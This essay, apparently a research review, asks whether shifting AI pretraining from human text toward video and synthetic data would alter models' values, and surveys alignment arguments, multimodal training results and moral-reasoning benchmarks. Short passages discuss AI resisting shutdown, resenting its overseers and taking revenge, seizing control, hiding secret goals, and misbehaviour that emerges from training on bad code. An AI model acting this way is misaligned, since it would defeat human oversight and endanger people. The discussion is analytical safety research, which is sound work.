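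Some alignment writers go further and argue that a model trained on human data learns human values with almost no extra effort. People's constant discussion of their values gives the model plenty of examples, and knowing what people want may be much simpler than knowing how to bring it about. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* disputes this. It argues that training favours simple solutions, and that this bias helps a model that acts smart in familiar situations to act smart in new ones, but does much less to help it act on human values.

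*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shapes models, supports both sides. It argues that data must matter a great deal, because most alignment methods work by shaping the training data. But it also argues that for many datasets, a simpler and dangerous solution fits nearly as well. For example, a model might see many conversations in which honest people talk to their friends. "Tell the truth" fits these conversations, but "agree with your friend" fits most of them too, because friends are usually right about everyday things. The data alone may not determine which one the model learns.

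Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, has a more basic objection. In a conversation with him, Scott Alexander asked why most children punished for stealing come to feel that stealing is wrong, instead of just learning not to get caught. Yudkowsky answered that children's brains are already prepared to learn that stealing is wrong. He compared this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the instructions for making fur are in the animal, and a different species in the same weather might grow nothing. He guessed that the human genome contains only about 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring the brain, but those instructions evolved over a long history of cooperation and cheating. In his view, the same childhood experiences would therefore not give an AI the same morals.

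Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Five-year-olds are bad at stealing and nearly always get caught, so they learn "never steal" and never revise it. If so, an ordinary learning system might acquire morals from experience without special preparation. Yudkowsky thought experimental psychology had ruled this out, because people are much better at spotting cheats than at solving abstract puzzles with the same logical structure. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also emphasizes innate drives. It concludes that someone would have to write code to give a hypothetical brain-like AI good social motives, which nobody yet knows how to do.

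If Yudkowsky is right, human text was never the source of human values, and a model loses less when developers remove that text. However, his objection is stronger against a system that learns morals as a child does, through reward and punishment. A language model learns to predict people who already have the innate drives. It doesn't need an innate aversion to stealing to predict what an honest person would do, and if post-training reliably makes it act as that person would, it has an honest disposition. The difficulty is making it do so reliably. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, for instance, the effect of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI faded as the tests became less like the documents.

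### Explicit norms and the gap between knowing and caring

Video can leave out the fact that decides a moral question, even when one written sentence would supply it. For example, an airport camera records a man lifting a suitcase off the carousel. He might be its owner, a thief, or someone whose own suitcase looks the same, and the footage could be identical in all three cases.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, explains why having these concepts early could matter. Today's models train first on vast amounts of human writing, so they have to learn what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness" long before post-training. These concepts are then available when later training begins to shape the model's motives. By contrast, natural selection could not make early humans care directly about spreading their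 genes, because they had no concept of a gene.

One objection is that a model could understand honesty without caring about it, as a con artist does. Carlsmith grants this, quoting the line "the genie knows but doesn't care".

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth imagines a computer model that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so it must in some sense contain their values, but nobody could find the part that represents those values or build an AI that pursues them. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a system represents human values in a form usable as a goal. Wentworth expects the values to be easier to find and use in real neural networks, because these can't track every detail and need summaries. Networks trained on images, for example, often have a simple internal signal for "tree". He gave a 70% chance that a broad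 class of predictive systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

He was much less hopeful that later training would make a network with that representation pursue it rather than a flawed stand-in, such as whatever earns approval from the people giving feedback. He gave this only a 10% to 20% chance. Multiplying that by the first probability gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He wrote this before chat assistants existed, and their generally decent behaviour is a reason to raise the second probability. But most of his pessimism was about this second step, and more human text would not obviously help with it.

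Wentworth's reasoning also counts against the idea that text is essential. He argues that any kind of model that predicts the real world well enough must contain human values somewhere, which would include a video model. But a model could predict the next second of the airport footage very accurately from how arms and suitcases move, without representing who owns what. It would need to represent ownership to predict the argument ten minutes later, and a model trained on short clips never has to predict that far ahead.

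### What the substitutes contain

Descriptive captions and encyclopedia-style rewrites can leave out motives and feelings, and simulations can leave out people altogether. Some alignment writers fear that a model that learned to reason mainly in synthetic environments would turn out more alien. It might still train on human text, but mostly to learn good English and what people like to hear.

Marks and colleagues give the extreme case of neural networks that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, starting from random parameters and with no human games to copy. Any goals we might attribute to such a network can't come from a human character, because its training included none. Marks and colleagues think language models might also become less like characters if they had to work with data unlike anything people perceive, such as genomes or readings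 from industrial sensors. This worry seems reasonable for a model trained mostly on proofs and simulated factories, but it is much less convincing for one trained on home videos and films, which are full of people.

The strongest objection is that what the training data contains matters more than whether it is text or video. Most of Microsoft AI's human-written training data was technical, and a recording of a family arguing over a will contains more about fairness than most software does, even if no one transcribes it. Model-written text can also state norms more explicitly than people usually do. Anthropic has trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the rules it wants them to follow and the reasons for those rules, before training them on examples of the behaviour. Few web pages explain a norm so thoroughly. The premise is more plausible if it means that developers are likely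 to replace human text with data that contains less about how people treat each other.

Text and video also share a limit. A commenter on *Self-supervised learning and AGI safety* doubted that a model trained to predict could be trusted on moral questions if it simply repeats the average human answer. Prediction training rewards a model for matching its data, not for being wiser than the data. This is true whether the model is trained on footage of how people behave in traffic or on what they write about it.

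### How much human writing would remain

A developer that replaces human text with video or synthetic data within a fixed training budget reduces the amount of human writing. That amount could also fall unintentionally, because AI now writes so much of the web. A developer could use 15 trillion tokens of web text for each of two successive models, and the second set could still contain less human writing.

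But developers usually turn to video because human text has run out, which counts against this premise. A developer in that position is already using all the suitable human text it has and would have little reason to discard it. Scarcity therefore mostly leads developers to add other data to their human text. They would need some other motive to replace the text, such as saving on computing or a belief that synthetic data is better.

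The theory behind *You Are What You Eat* can show why the difference matters. It deals with Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning, and in its simplest approximation each possible solution gets a score

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The solution with the lowest score wins. Take "tell the truth" and "agree with your friend" again, and suppose that the first predicts 100,000 examples of human writing better by 0.01 per example, but has a $\lambda$ that is higher by 10. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that video gives no information about which of the two is right.

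| Training examples | Truth's gain in accuracy | Truth's cost in complexity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 text | 1,000 | 115 | Tell the truth |
| 100,000 text and 300,000 video | 1,000 | 129 | Tell the truth |
| 25,000 text and 75,000 video | 250 | 115 | Tell the truth |
| 1,000 text and 99,000 video | 10 | 115 | Agree with your friend |

Adding three video examples for every text example hardly changes anything. Replacing three quarters of the text cuts the margin sharply but doesn't change the winner, while replacing 99% changes it. If real training is anything like this, the amount of human writing matters much more than its share, and a model could lose a lot of text before its dispositions changed, perhaps suddenly. But real training differs from this ideal. For example, a network of limited size might lose some of what it had learned from text to make room for video, and then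 the share would matter too.

### Whether later training could make up the loss

Post-training can't include an example of every situation, so a model has to generalize from the examples it gets. Suppose they show an assistant refusing to help with fraud. A model trained on text about thousands of honest people might infer that the assistant would also admit to a billing mistake, because people who refuse to help with fraud tend to admit their mistakes too. A model with a less developed idea of honesty might learn only to refuse requests that mention fraud. On this view, post-training works well today because base models are trained on so much human text, and the same examples would achieve less on a base model trained on less of it.

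But the developer could write more examples, cover more situations, or add documents that explain honesty directly. If post-training can select one character out of thousands with relatively little data, proponents of the argument need to explain why it couldn't also repair a weak character.

Still, later training could override pretraining without restoring what was lost. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any human-like character. They didn't notice this happening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that is only their impression. If it did happen, pretraining text would matter less, and the resulting model might be less human anyway. Whether later training can make up for lost text therefore depends on what it rewards, since rewards for fixing software would do little to teach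 a model how to treat a customer.

### Whether a safe model has to be human-like

If the shift to video and synthetic data does make models less human, how bad would that be? In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods already produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. They expect a superintelligent AI with such drives to take control and create a world that is worthless by human standards. On their view, keeping more human text in pretraining would not be nearly enough to prevent this.

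Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motives are alien, but he doesn't think disaster follows. He says the argument for disaster seems to assume an AI that shapes the whole future according to its own values, which would then have to be exactly right. He wants developers to aim for a more modest AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The refusal should apply to the action itself, just as a person who is honest in this sense won't tell a lie now even if refusing means telling five later.

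In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith imagined someone who is "shmonest", guided by a concept slightly different from honesty. This person would refuse slightly different actions than an honest person would, but might still be safe to work with. He also compared alien motives to image classifiers, which can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable enough on ordinary photos. Alien motives would be catastrophic only if they went wrong in a dangerous way in the situations that matter.

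This is a good reply to the claim that any difference from human values is fatal, but Carlsmith admits its limits. An AI that searches hard for ways to reach a goal may find the cases where "shmonesty" permits what honesty forbids. Alien motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in AIs smarter than people. He thinks human-likeness matters enough in philosophy to treat that area separately, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

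Marks and colleagues also see predictability as an advantage of human-like models. If a model's bad behaviour comes from ambition, paranoia or resentment, researchers know what to look for. They can collect written examples of resentful people, see how the model represents them, and check whether the same pattern appears when the model is performing tasks. A model trained on less human writing might behave just as well in tests but be harder to check. This seems a more likely result of the shift than a model with monstrous goals.

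### The vices in human writing

Human writing also contains fraud, racism, advice on manipulating people, and many stories in which intelligent machines turn against their makers. Someone who accepts that a model's dispositions come from pretraining data could therefore conclude that less human text would be an improvement.

The stories about machines may matter most, because a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues worry that it will then draw on the Terminator or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have taught the model to give that answer.

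Villains in the pretraining data could also make small mistakes in later training more harmful. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues found that training a model on a small amount of bad code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's write-up of an interview with Evans, he thinks the model is most likely playing a role. A model can only play a malicious character convincingly if it has learned what malicious characters are like.

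Even decent human characters may be poor examples for an AI to learn from. A person whose employer could switch them off, edit their memory and make thousands of copies of them would have good reason to object. Carlsmith says in his talk that human-likeness "could be good or bad" partly for this reason. Marks and colleagues think a model might come to portray the Assistant as resenting its treatment and even taking revenge. They would like models to learn from characters who are comfortable being switched off. Fiction contains few such characters, so someone has to write them, and Anthropic already uses synthetic stories for this purpose.

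These are good reasons to be selective about human text, but they don't show that having less of it would help. In the earlier example, a base model gives 80% weight to an honest clerk and 20% to a dishonest one. If a developer removes half of all human writing at random, both clerks lose half their examples and the weights may well stay at 80 and 20. To change the weights, the developer has to remove examples of dishonest clerks in particular or add examples of honest ones. Removing dishonesty altogether has a drawback too, because a model that has never read about fraud may not recognise it when a customer tries it. The substitutes for human text also contain bad behaviour, since films have plenty of villains and many video games reward killing.

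### What evidence would count

Each premise makes a prediction that someone could test, at least in small models.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions come largely from pretraining data | Models with different pretraining and the same post-training act differently, even in unfamiliar situations | They act alike, or differ only in situations close to the text that changed |
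| Human writing makes norms, reasons and inner states most explicit | Models learn to tell a kind lie from a cruel one much sooner from writing than from footage | A model that has had no words or captions in training learns such distinctions about as well |
| The substitutes contain less of this, or distort it | Swapping ordinary writing about people for video or synthetic text weakens norm knowledge or human-modelling | Models do as well on footage of conversations or on synthetic explanations of norms |
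| The shift would reduce the amount of human writing | Developers' data mixes contain fewer distinct tokens of human writing from one model to the next | The mixes keep the same human writing and add other data to it |
| Later training would not make up the loss | Differences remain after developers adapt post-training to the new base model | A modest amount of extra post-training removes the differences, including under pressure |

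If the argument for less human text is right, models should behave better as developers remove ordinary human writing, even without choosing what to remove. If behaviour improves only when developers remove particular kinds of text, that would support filtering rather than a general move away from human writing.

Researchers making any of these comparisons would also need models of similar ability. Otherwise, a model that had only become worse at reading might seem to have become less honest.

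## What happens when video is added to text

Nobody appears to have replaced human text with video at scale and then tested a model's values. The two closest experiments, both from 2026, added video to a language model's training and checked whether the model still handled language well. Tong and colleagues trained models on text and video together from the start, while Hwang and colleagues added video after a model had been pretrained on text.

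### One model with two losses

Tong and colleagues' model learns text with the ordinary next-token loss. For video, an image encoder turns each frame into 256 lists of numbers, and training blends these with random noise. The model has to work out how to get from the noise back to the real frame, with the earlier frames as a guide. If $z_0$ is the clean frame and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the model sees

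$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

where $t$ is a random number between 0 (only noise) and 1 (the clean frame). The correct direction from noise to frame is $z_0 - \epsilon$. The visual loss is the average squared distance between that direction and the model's prediction $v_\theta$:

$$L_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta - (z_0 - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

Training then lowers a weighted sum of the two losses:

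$$L = \lambda_{\text{text}}\,L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{visual}}\,L_{\text{visual}}$$

The loss weights, by default 1 for text and 3 for visual data, matter because the two tasks share parameters. Suppose a small change to those parameters would lower the visual loss by 0.02 and raise the text loss by 0.05. With the default weights, the total loss would fall by 0.01, so training would move the model toward the change even though it makes the model worse at text. With equal weights, the total loss would rise by 0.03, and training would move the model away from the change. A model can therefore lose some of what it learned from text even if the developer keeps all of that text in the training data.

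Tong and colleagues saw such a trade-off when they let the weights adjust automatically during training. The model's pictures matched their descriptions better, with a benchmark score of 0.612 instead of 0.570, but its text perplexity rose from 15.06 to 15.36. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 15, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

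### Adding video from the start

A model built from a finished language model has already learned a lot from text, so it is hard to tell what joint training adds. Tong and colleagues therefore trained from scratch, using as much text as their text-only baseline received plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. At their rate of one frame per second, that many tokens of video would be about 64 years of footage.

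The model that also trained on raw video predicted new web text slightly better than the baseline. It did slightly worse on Notes, an internal collection less like the training text. Adding captioned web images led to worse predictions than adding video on both collections. Adding a mix of video, captioned images and footage labelled with movements gave results in between.

Captions may do more harm than the video itself because they are an unusual kind of text. Tong and colleagues measured how far three sets of captions lay from ordinary web text, using cosine distance, where 0 means no difference in direction. The distance was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for captions from a stock-photo library, and 0.286 for captions that a model had rewritten. Models trained with the more distant sets predicted text less well, especially on Notes. Three sets are too few to establish a pattern,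 but if it holds, the words that come with a video could affect a model's norms more than the video does. A developer who adds a billion captioned clips also adds a billion short descriptions of visible things, which changes what the model learns about the topics people write about.

The differences were small and inconsistent, so adding visual data seems to have had little effect on average text prediction. In a separate set of runs, Tong and colleagues compared models trained with about 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. A model trained on both text and images had slightly lower (better) perplexity than a text-only model on web text (13.3 against 13.6) and on Notes (23.7 against 23.8). With a different architecture, the text-only model did slightly better on web text (12.0 against 12.3).

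However, an average can hide a decline that matters for values. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on understanding someone's motives, and that the loss on those tokens rises by 0.5, a serious decline. The average loss would rise by only 0.005, taking perplexity from 15 to about 15.08. Tong and colleagues saw a change of nearly that size, from 15.13 to 15.06, when they switched to a different image encoder. Someone looking only at the overall figure would not notice that the model had become much worse at understanding motives.

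### How separate parameters might protect text

In each layer of these models, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token individually. Tong and colleagues gave text tokens and visual tokens their own feed-forward networks but kept attention shared. Text perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and picture quality improved slightly.

Separate networks could protect what a model learned from text. Raw video contains no words, so its tokens pass through the visual network, and training on them has little or no direct effect on the text network. If some of what the model knows about lying is stored in the text network, years of traffic footage won't overwrite it. The protection is incomplete because video can still change the shared attention, and therefore how the model combines words. The improvement could also be due to extra parameters, since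 the model with separate networks had 2.3 billion instead of 1.5 billion, although it used only 1.5 billion for any one token.

A model can also learn how much to separate its processing of text and images. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Tong and colleagues examined a model with 256 experts per layer, 16 of which handle each token. They called an expert a text expert if the router picked it more than three times as often for text as for images. Most experts were text experts, even though part of the training pushed the router to use all experts evenly. The early layers had mostly text experts, while later layers had more experts that handled images or both.

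If a model keeps text and vision apart, it might not apply norms it learned from text to what its camera shows in a kitchen, for example. Tong and colleagues have some evidence that knowledge crosses between the two. When they asked models for pictures that require facts about science or culture, the mixture-of-experts model scored highest, ahead of a model that kept text and vision more strictly apart. The choice of image encoder mattered more. Models whose encoders capture what a picture means scored three to four times as high as those whose encoders mostly compress its appearance. But these models were turning written requests into pictures, and a model that has to judge what it sees must carry knowledge in the opposite direction.

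Tong and colleagues also estimated how the best amount of each kind of data grows with model size, and their results suggest that future data mixes could contain much more video. In models without experts, the amount of visual data needed per text token grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. If the mix started at equal amounts at 1 billion parameters, text would make up about 7% of the tokens at 100 billion and 2% at 1 trillion. In models with experts, the increases are only about 5-fold and 10-fold. These are long extrapolations from small models, and developers could follow them by adding video without removing text. But a developer with a fixed budget who took them seriously would have a reason to replace text with video.

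### Adding video after text

Hwang and colleagues did much less to preserve what their model had learned from text. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 64.4 billion visual tokens with no accompanying text, and this training could change every parameter. They then used 3.9 million images with accompanying text for instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Their baseline was the original Qwen3-1.7B with the same instruction tuning, so the two models differed only in the video training.

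| Test (% correct) | Original model | Instruction tuning only | Video, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Average of the nine commonsense and knowledge tests | 55.6 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

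The model trained with video averaged 48.9 across 14 tests, slightly above the baseline's 48.0, and most of that advantage came from two reasoning tests, GSM8K and BBH. BBH scores are very noisy. Hwang and colleagues report that two instruction-tuning runs from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points on BBH. A difference that large on one test moves the average by 0.84 points, nearly the whole gap between the two models. The result is good evidence that the video did no large damage, but only weak evidence that it helped.

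Of the tests in either experiment, Social IQa comes closest to measuring how well a model understands people. The model reads about an everyday situation and answers a question about it, such as how someone will feel or what they will do next. Adding video made no visible difference to the score. But each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, and the original model scored only 44%. A small model this weak has little ability to lose, so the experiment couldn't detect a loss that might occur in a larger model with a finer understanding of people.

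The way Hwang and colleagues trained the model may also explain why it forgot so little. Their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was a thirtieth of Tong and colleagues' peak rate, so each update disturbed less of what the model had already learned. They also tested the model only after instruction tuning had trained it on text again, so some of its language ability may have declined during the video training and then recovered.

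Captions again looked slightly worse for language than raw video. When Hwang and colleagues had the model predict a written caption of each frame instead of the next visual token, its text average was 47.4, whether the caption described the current frame or the next one. That is 1.5 points lower than with raw video, though the difference could be partly noise. The result fits Tong and colleagues' finding that captions can pull a model away from ordinary writing, although it seems odd that training on words would leave a model worse at language than training only on pictures.

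Neither experiment measured values, and neither removed human text to make room for the video. The models were also small, and neither group trained them to act as assistants that have to treat people well. Someone could learn more with fairly little extra work by running existing moral tests on the finished models, for example to check whether the model trained with video still distinguishes a lie that protects a brother from one that humiliates him.

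### The same moral case in words and in pictures

A model trained on video might keep its knowledge of norms but fail to apply it to what it sees. It could say that reading someone's diary is wrong and still not object when its camera shows a person doing it. Researchers can test for this in vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Many of these began as language models and were trained on images later, so they probably learned most of their explicit norms from text.

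*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same moral dilemmas in three forms. In text form, the model read a short description. In image form, it saw a video-game-style scene with the description written in it. In caption form, it described the picture and copied out the words, then decided using only these notes. The caption and image forms contain roughly the same information, so comparing them shows the effect of deciding directly from a picture.

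One set of dilemmas asked whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with ratios ranging from ten sacrificed to save one to one sacrificed to save ten. In text, Llama 3.2 90B chose the sacrifice about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With images, it chose the sacrifice 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely chose the sacrifice in text but nearly always did with images, even when that meant killing ten people to save one.

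Other moral distinctions weakened too. In text, Llama's odds of acting were about a third lower when it had to harm someone as a means of saving others, but with images this made almost no difference. In text, LLaVA was slightly less likely to act if it would benefit personally, but with images personal benefit raised its odds of acting by more than half. The models' preferences for saving people over animals and poor people over rich ones also shrank towards zero, though losing the second preference is not obviously a moral decline.

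Results with captions were often much closer to those with text, so the models had not lost their moral knowledge. They seemed to use it more when they first described the scene in words. Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like people's fast, intuitive judgment, while text prompts slower reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models may reason less well from words inside an image than from typed words. They could copy the words in the pictures almost perfectly, but copying a sentence is easier than reasoning from it. If this explanation is right, the results reflect how the models read text in images more than how they judge what they see.

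Yang and colleagues also think safety training may be a cause, because developers apply most of it to text. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer the dilemmas when given them as text or captions, but almost never when given them as images. But its choices were more consistent across the three forms than those of most other models, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve.

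Adding pictures can also make models less willing to do harm. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a scene from the game *Detroit: Become Human* in which the player, an android detective, can shoot another android in return for information that would help protect people. It gave 12 models the dilemma as plain text and again as part of the game, with screenshots and dialogue. Nine of the 12 changed their choices significantly, by a fairly lenient standard, and all nine became less willing to shoot in the game version. GPT-4.1 mini went from always shooting to never shooting, and o3 went from shooting 87% of the time to 0%.

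The screenshots explain only part of the change, because the game also adds a story. Among seven of the models tested with each separately, dialogue alone reduced shooting more than pictures alone in three, pictures reduced it more in two, and the effects were about equal in the other two. For o3, dialogue alone lowered the rate from 87% to 64%, pictures alone lowered it to 40%, and both together lowered it to 18%. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the android's life counts. The benchmark scores a refusal to shoot as a failure to prevent harm to people, but many players would call it mercy. These are all older models, and the result mainly suggests that a model's answer to a written dilemma poorly predicts what it will do when shown the same situation.

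Some newer tests record where the moral information comes from. *MM-SCALE* (2026) has models rank the acceptability of several actions for the same picture, and human labels mark whether each judgment depends on the text, the image or both. A model could rank actions well across the whole collection and still put those for one picture in the wrong order, for example if it has learned that stealing is usually worse than shouting but ignores a detail in the picture that makes this particular shout cruel. The Moralise collection, which *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses to test how stable models' judgments are, has similar labels for 2,566 image-text pairs.

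### Social norms in first-person video

Most everyday norms concern small things, such as how close to stand or when to offer help. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models' grasp of these norms with 1,853 questions about clips from wearable cameras. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best reason for it. Keeping your distance would be safer, but helping would be more cooperative, and the best answer is to reach dry ground first.

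People chose both the action and the reason correctly 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rezaei and colleagues also tested some models without the video, giving them either no information about the scene or a description written by another model.

| Model (% with both action and reason correct) | No information | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
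| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |

The scores with no information are low partly because Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the scene. Both models did much better with the video than with the description, whereas in Yang and colleagues' dilemmas, models often made more sensible choices from descriptions than from pictures. This may be because those pictures contained the whole dilemma in words, while a description of a hike can easily leave out how deep the mud is or how worried the partner looks. A developer who trains a model on captions of videos might lose these details.

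When Rezaei and colleagues examined models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks, they attributed over 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. The models usually recognised what was in the scene but misjudged which actions were sensible or which norm should take priority.

In a small experiment with 543 of these questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) found that models were less accurate when an added wrong option described something actually happening in the video than when it came from an unrelated video. GPT-4o's accuracy was 42% instead of 58%, and it chose the option from the scene 35% of the time. A Gemini model's accuracy was 32% instead of 63%, and it chose that option 52% of the time. The models seem to have confused what someone in the scene was doing with what they themselves should do next. This mistake would be especially worrying in a model trained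 mainly on footage of what people do.

The gap between human and model scores on EgoNormia may be less clear than the human score suggests. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review the benchmark's answers. The reviewers often disagreed with them, usually because the answer gave too little weight to immediate safety or to coordinating with others. For one clip, the official answer was about tidying up later and ignored a running lawnmower. Li and colleagues then collected new annotations, in which people listed the actions they considered reasonable. When two people annotated the same clip, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to choose. So a model that picks a different action from the official one may still have chosen reasonably. But since people scored 92.4% on the original questions, disputed answers probably don't explain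 most of the gap.

Li and colleagues also had 12 models suggest actions themselves and link each one to visible facts and reasons. The models often named plausible actions and relevant facts, but they had trouble listing the full range of reasonable actions and connecting each to the right facts. For example, a model might suggest moving a child away from the mower and justify it by saying the garden is untidy.

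Results from November 2026 suggest that the gap remains in newer models. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, tested 45 models on first-person video, showing them only the footage up to the moment of each question. The best model scored 93.6% at noticing social cues such as where someone was looking. But no model reached 14.7% at getting its whole reaction right, which meant correctly choosing whether to step in, what kind of action to take, exactly what to do and, where relevant, what kind of thing to say. This strict scoring explains some of the drop, since a model that got each of four parts right 60% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 13% of the time. A plainer failure was that when there was not yet enough evidence to tell what someone wanted, models guessed anyway in 26% to 51% of cases, depending on the group of models.

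*NormGym* (2026) uses social interactions to compare how recent models and people follow norms. To succeed, a player has to complete a task and respect the norms of the situation, such as who may enter a place or how to divide something.

| Player | Completed the task and followed the norm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
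| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| A language model that already knew the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| A planning program that ignored norms | 0% | 100% |

A language model that already knew the relevant norm did about as well as people, so the main difficulty was working out which norm applied rather than following it. The gap also varied by type of norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69% of cases about access but only 30% of cases about sharing things out. People also found sharing hardest, succeeding in 67% of those cases. Stronger models released since may have narrowed the gap.

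More video in pretraining might help models see such situations more clearly. Hwang and colleagues' video training raised their model's score on EgoSchema, a test of understanding long first-person videos, from 45.2% to 50.0%. But better perception can fix only perception errors. If these made up less than a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on EgoNormia, removing them all would raise its score from 53.7% to about 65% at most, still far below the 92.4% that people achieved.

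## What video and simulation teach about people without words

Every model in those experiments had also learned from text, so their scores don't measure what a model could learn from video without text. Suppose a model trains only on silent footage, such as a ten-second clip in which a woman drops her wallet at a bus stop and walks on. A man picks it up, runs after her and holds it out, and she smiles and takes it.

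| What the pixels show | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| The man picks up the wallet and runs | Whether he is kind, wants a reward or has noticed a policeman |
| The woman keeps walking | She believes the wallet is still in her bag |
| She smiles and takes it | The wallet was hers already, so this is not a present |
| He gives it back | Keeping it would have been wrong |

The last row is the hardest to learn from footage because it concerns something that didn't happen. Thousands of similar clips could teach a model that people return wallets, just as other clips could teach it that people open umbrellas in the rain. Both would be learned as common behavior, though only returning a wallet is a duty. On film, that difference appears mainly when someone breaks the pattern, because people shout at a thief but not at someone who goes without an umbrella.

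A model could learn from video that some acts tend to come before angry faces, which would be a rough norm learned without words. But people also look angry when their team loses. And nobody looks angry at a thief whom nobody saw, so the model might learn something closer to "don't get caught" than "don't steal". The harm from a theft may also come an hour later and somewhere else, when the victim can't pay for her shopping, and a short clip wouldn't show both events.

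Sound can add human language to video. If a bystander says "Most people would have kept that", the clip contains a comment on what people do, and perhaps a hint of what they should do. At a typical 150 words a minute, speech produces about three tokens a second, so a million hours of video in which people talked throughout would contain about 11 billion tokens of speech. Basic moral recognition in Reblitz-Richardson's small text model levelled off after about 19 billion tokens, so the speech in a large video collection might teach a model much of this basic recognition. Access to audio or transcripts may affect a video model's norms more than the number of hours of video in its training data.

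### What people choose to film

Footage is also a biased sample of what people do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in a city find 1,000 wallets, return 700 and keep 300. People rarely post footage of returns, but shops post security footage of thieves. If 5% of the returns and 20% of the thefts end up online, the training data will contain 35 returns and 60 thefts, and a model trained on it will predict that people keep wallets 63% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Writing is selective too, but someone who writes about a theft usually shows that they disapprove.

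Fiction may partly correct this. Films show a lot of crime, but they often also show the criminal getting caught and the victim grieving, so the consequences are easier to see than in real life. Staged kindness and pranks would distort a model's expectations in other ways.

Researchers' own collections have a different bias. In *InternVideo-Next*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on 1.1 million clips, mostly from collections made for recognising actions. Such clips show actions with clear names, like dancing, cooking or juggling. A model could learn a lot about these actions from them, but very little about what people do when a customer overpays. By contrast, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a model trained on BabyView, about 868 hours of video from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. This footage is much closer to ordinary life, but it mostly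 shows what a small child sees, with adults who are looking after the child.

### What models learn from silent video

The V-JEPA models are among the best tests of learning without words. During training, V-JEPA sees a video with parts hidden and predicts an internal description of the missing parts, with no captions or labels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) borrowed a method from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events they don't expect. It measures the model's surprise at each moment as

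$$S_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the description the model predicted and $z_t$ is the description of what actually appeared. If a ball rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen lifts, a model that expects objects to go on existing should have a high $S_t$. V-JEPA picked up some of this basic physics from video alone.

The same method could test whether a model recognizes goals. A researcher could show a hand repeatedly reaching for a cup on the left, with a book on the right, then switch the two objects. A model that had learned the person's goal should have a higher prediction error if the hand goes left to the book than if it goes right to the cup. Tests like this exist for simple animated characters, but the V-JEPA results concern physics.

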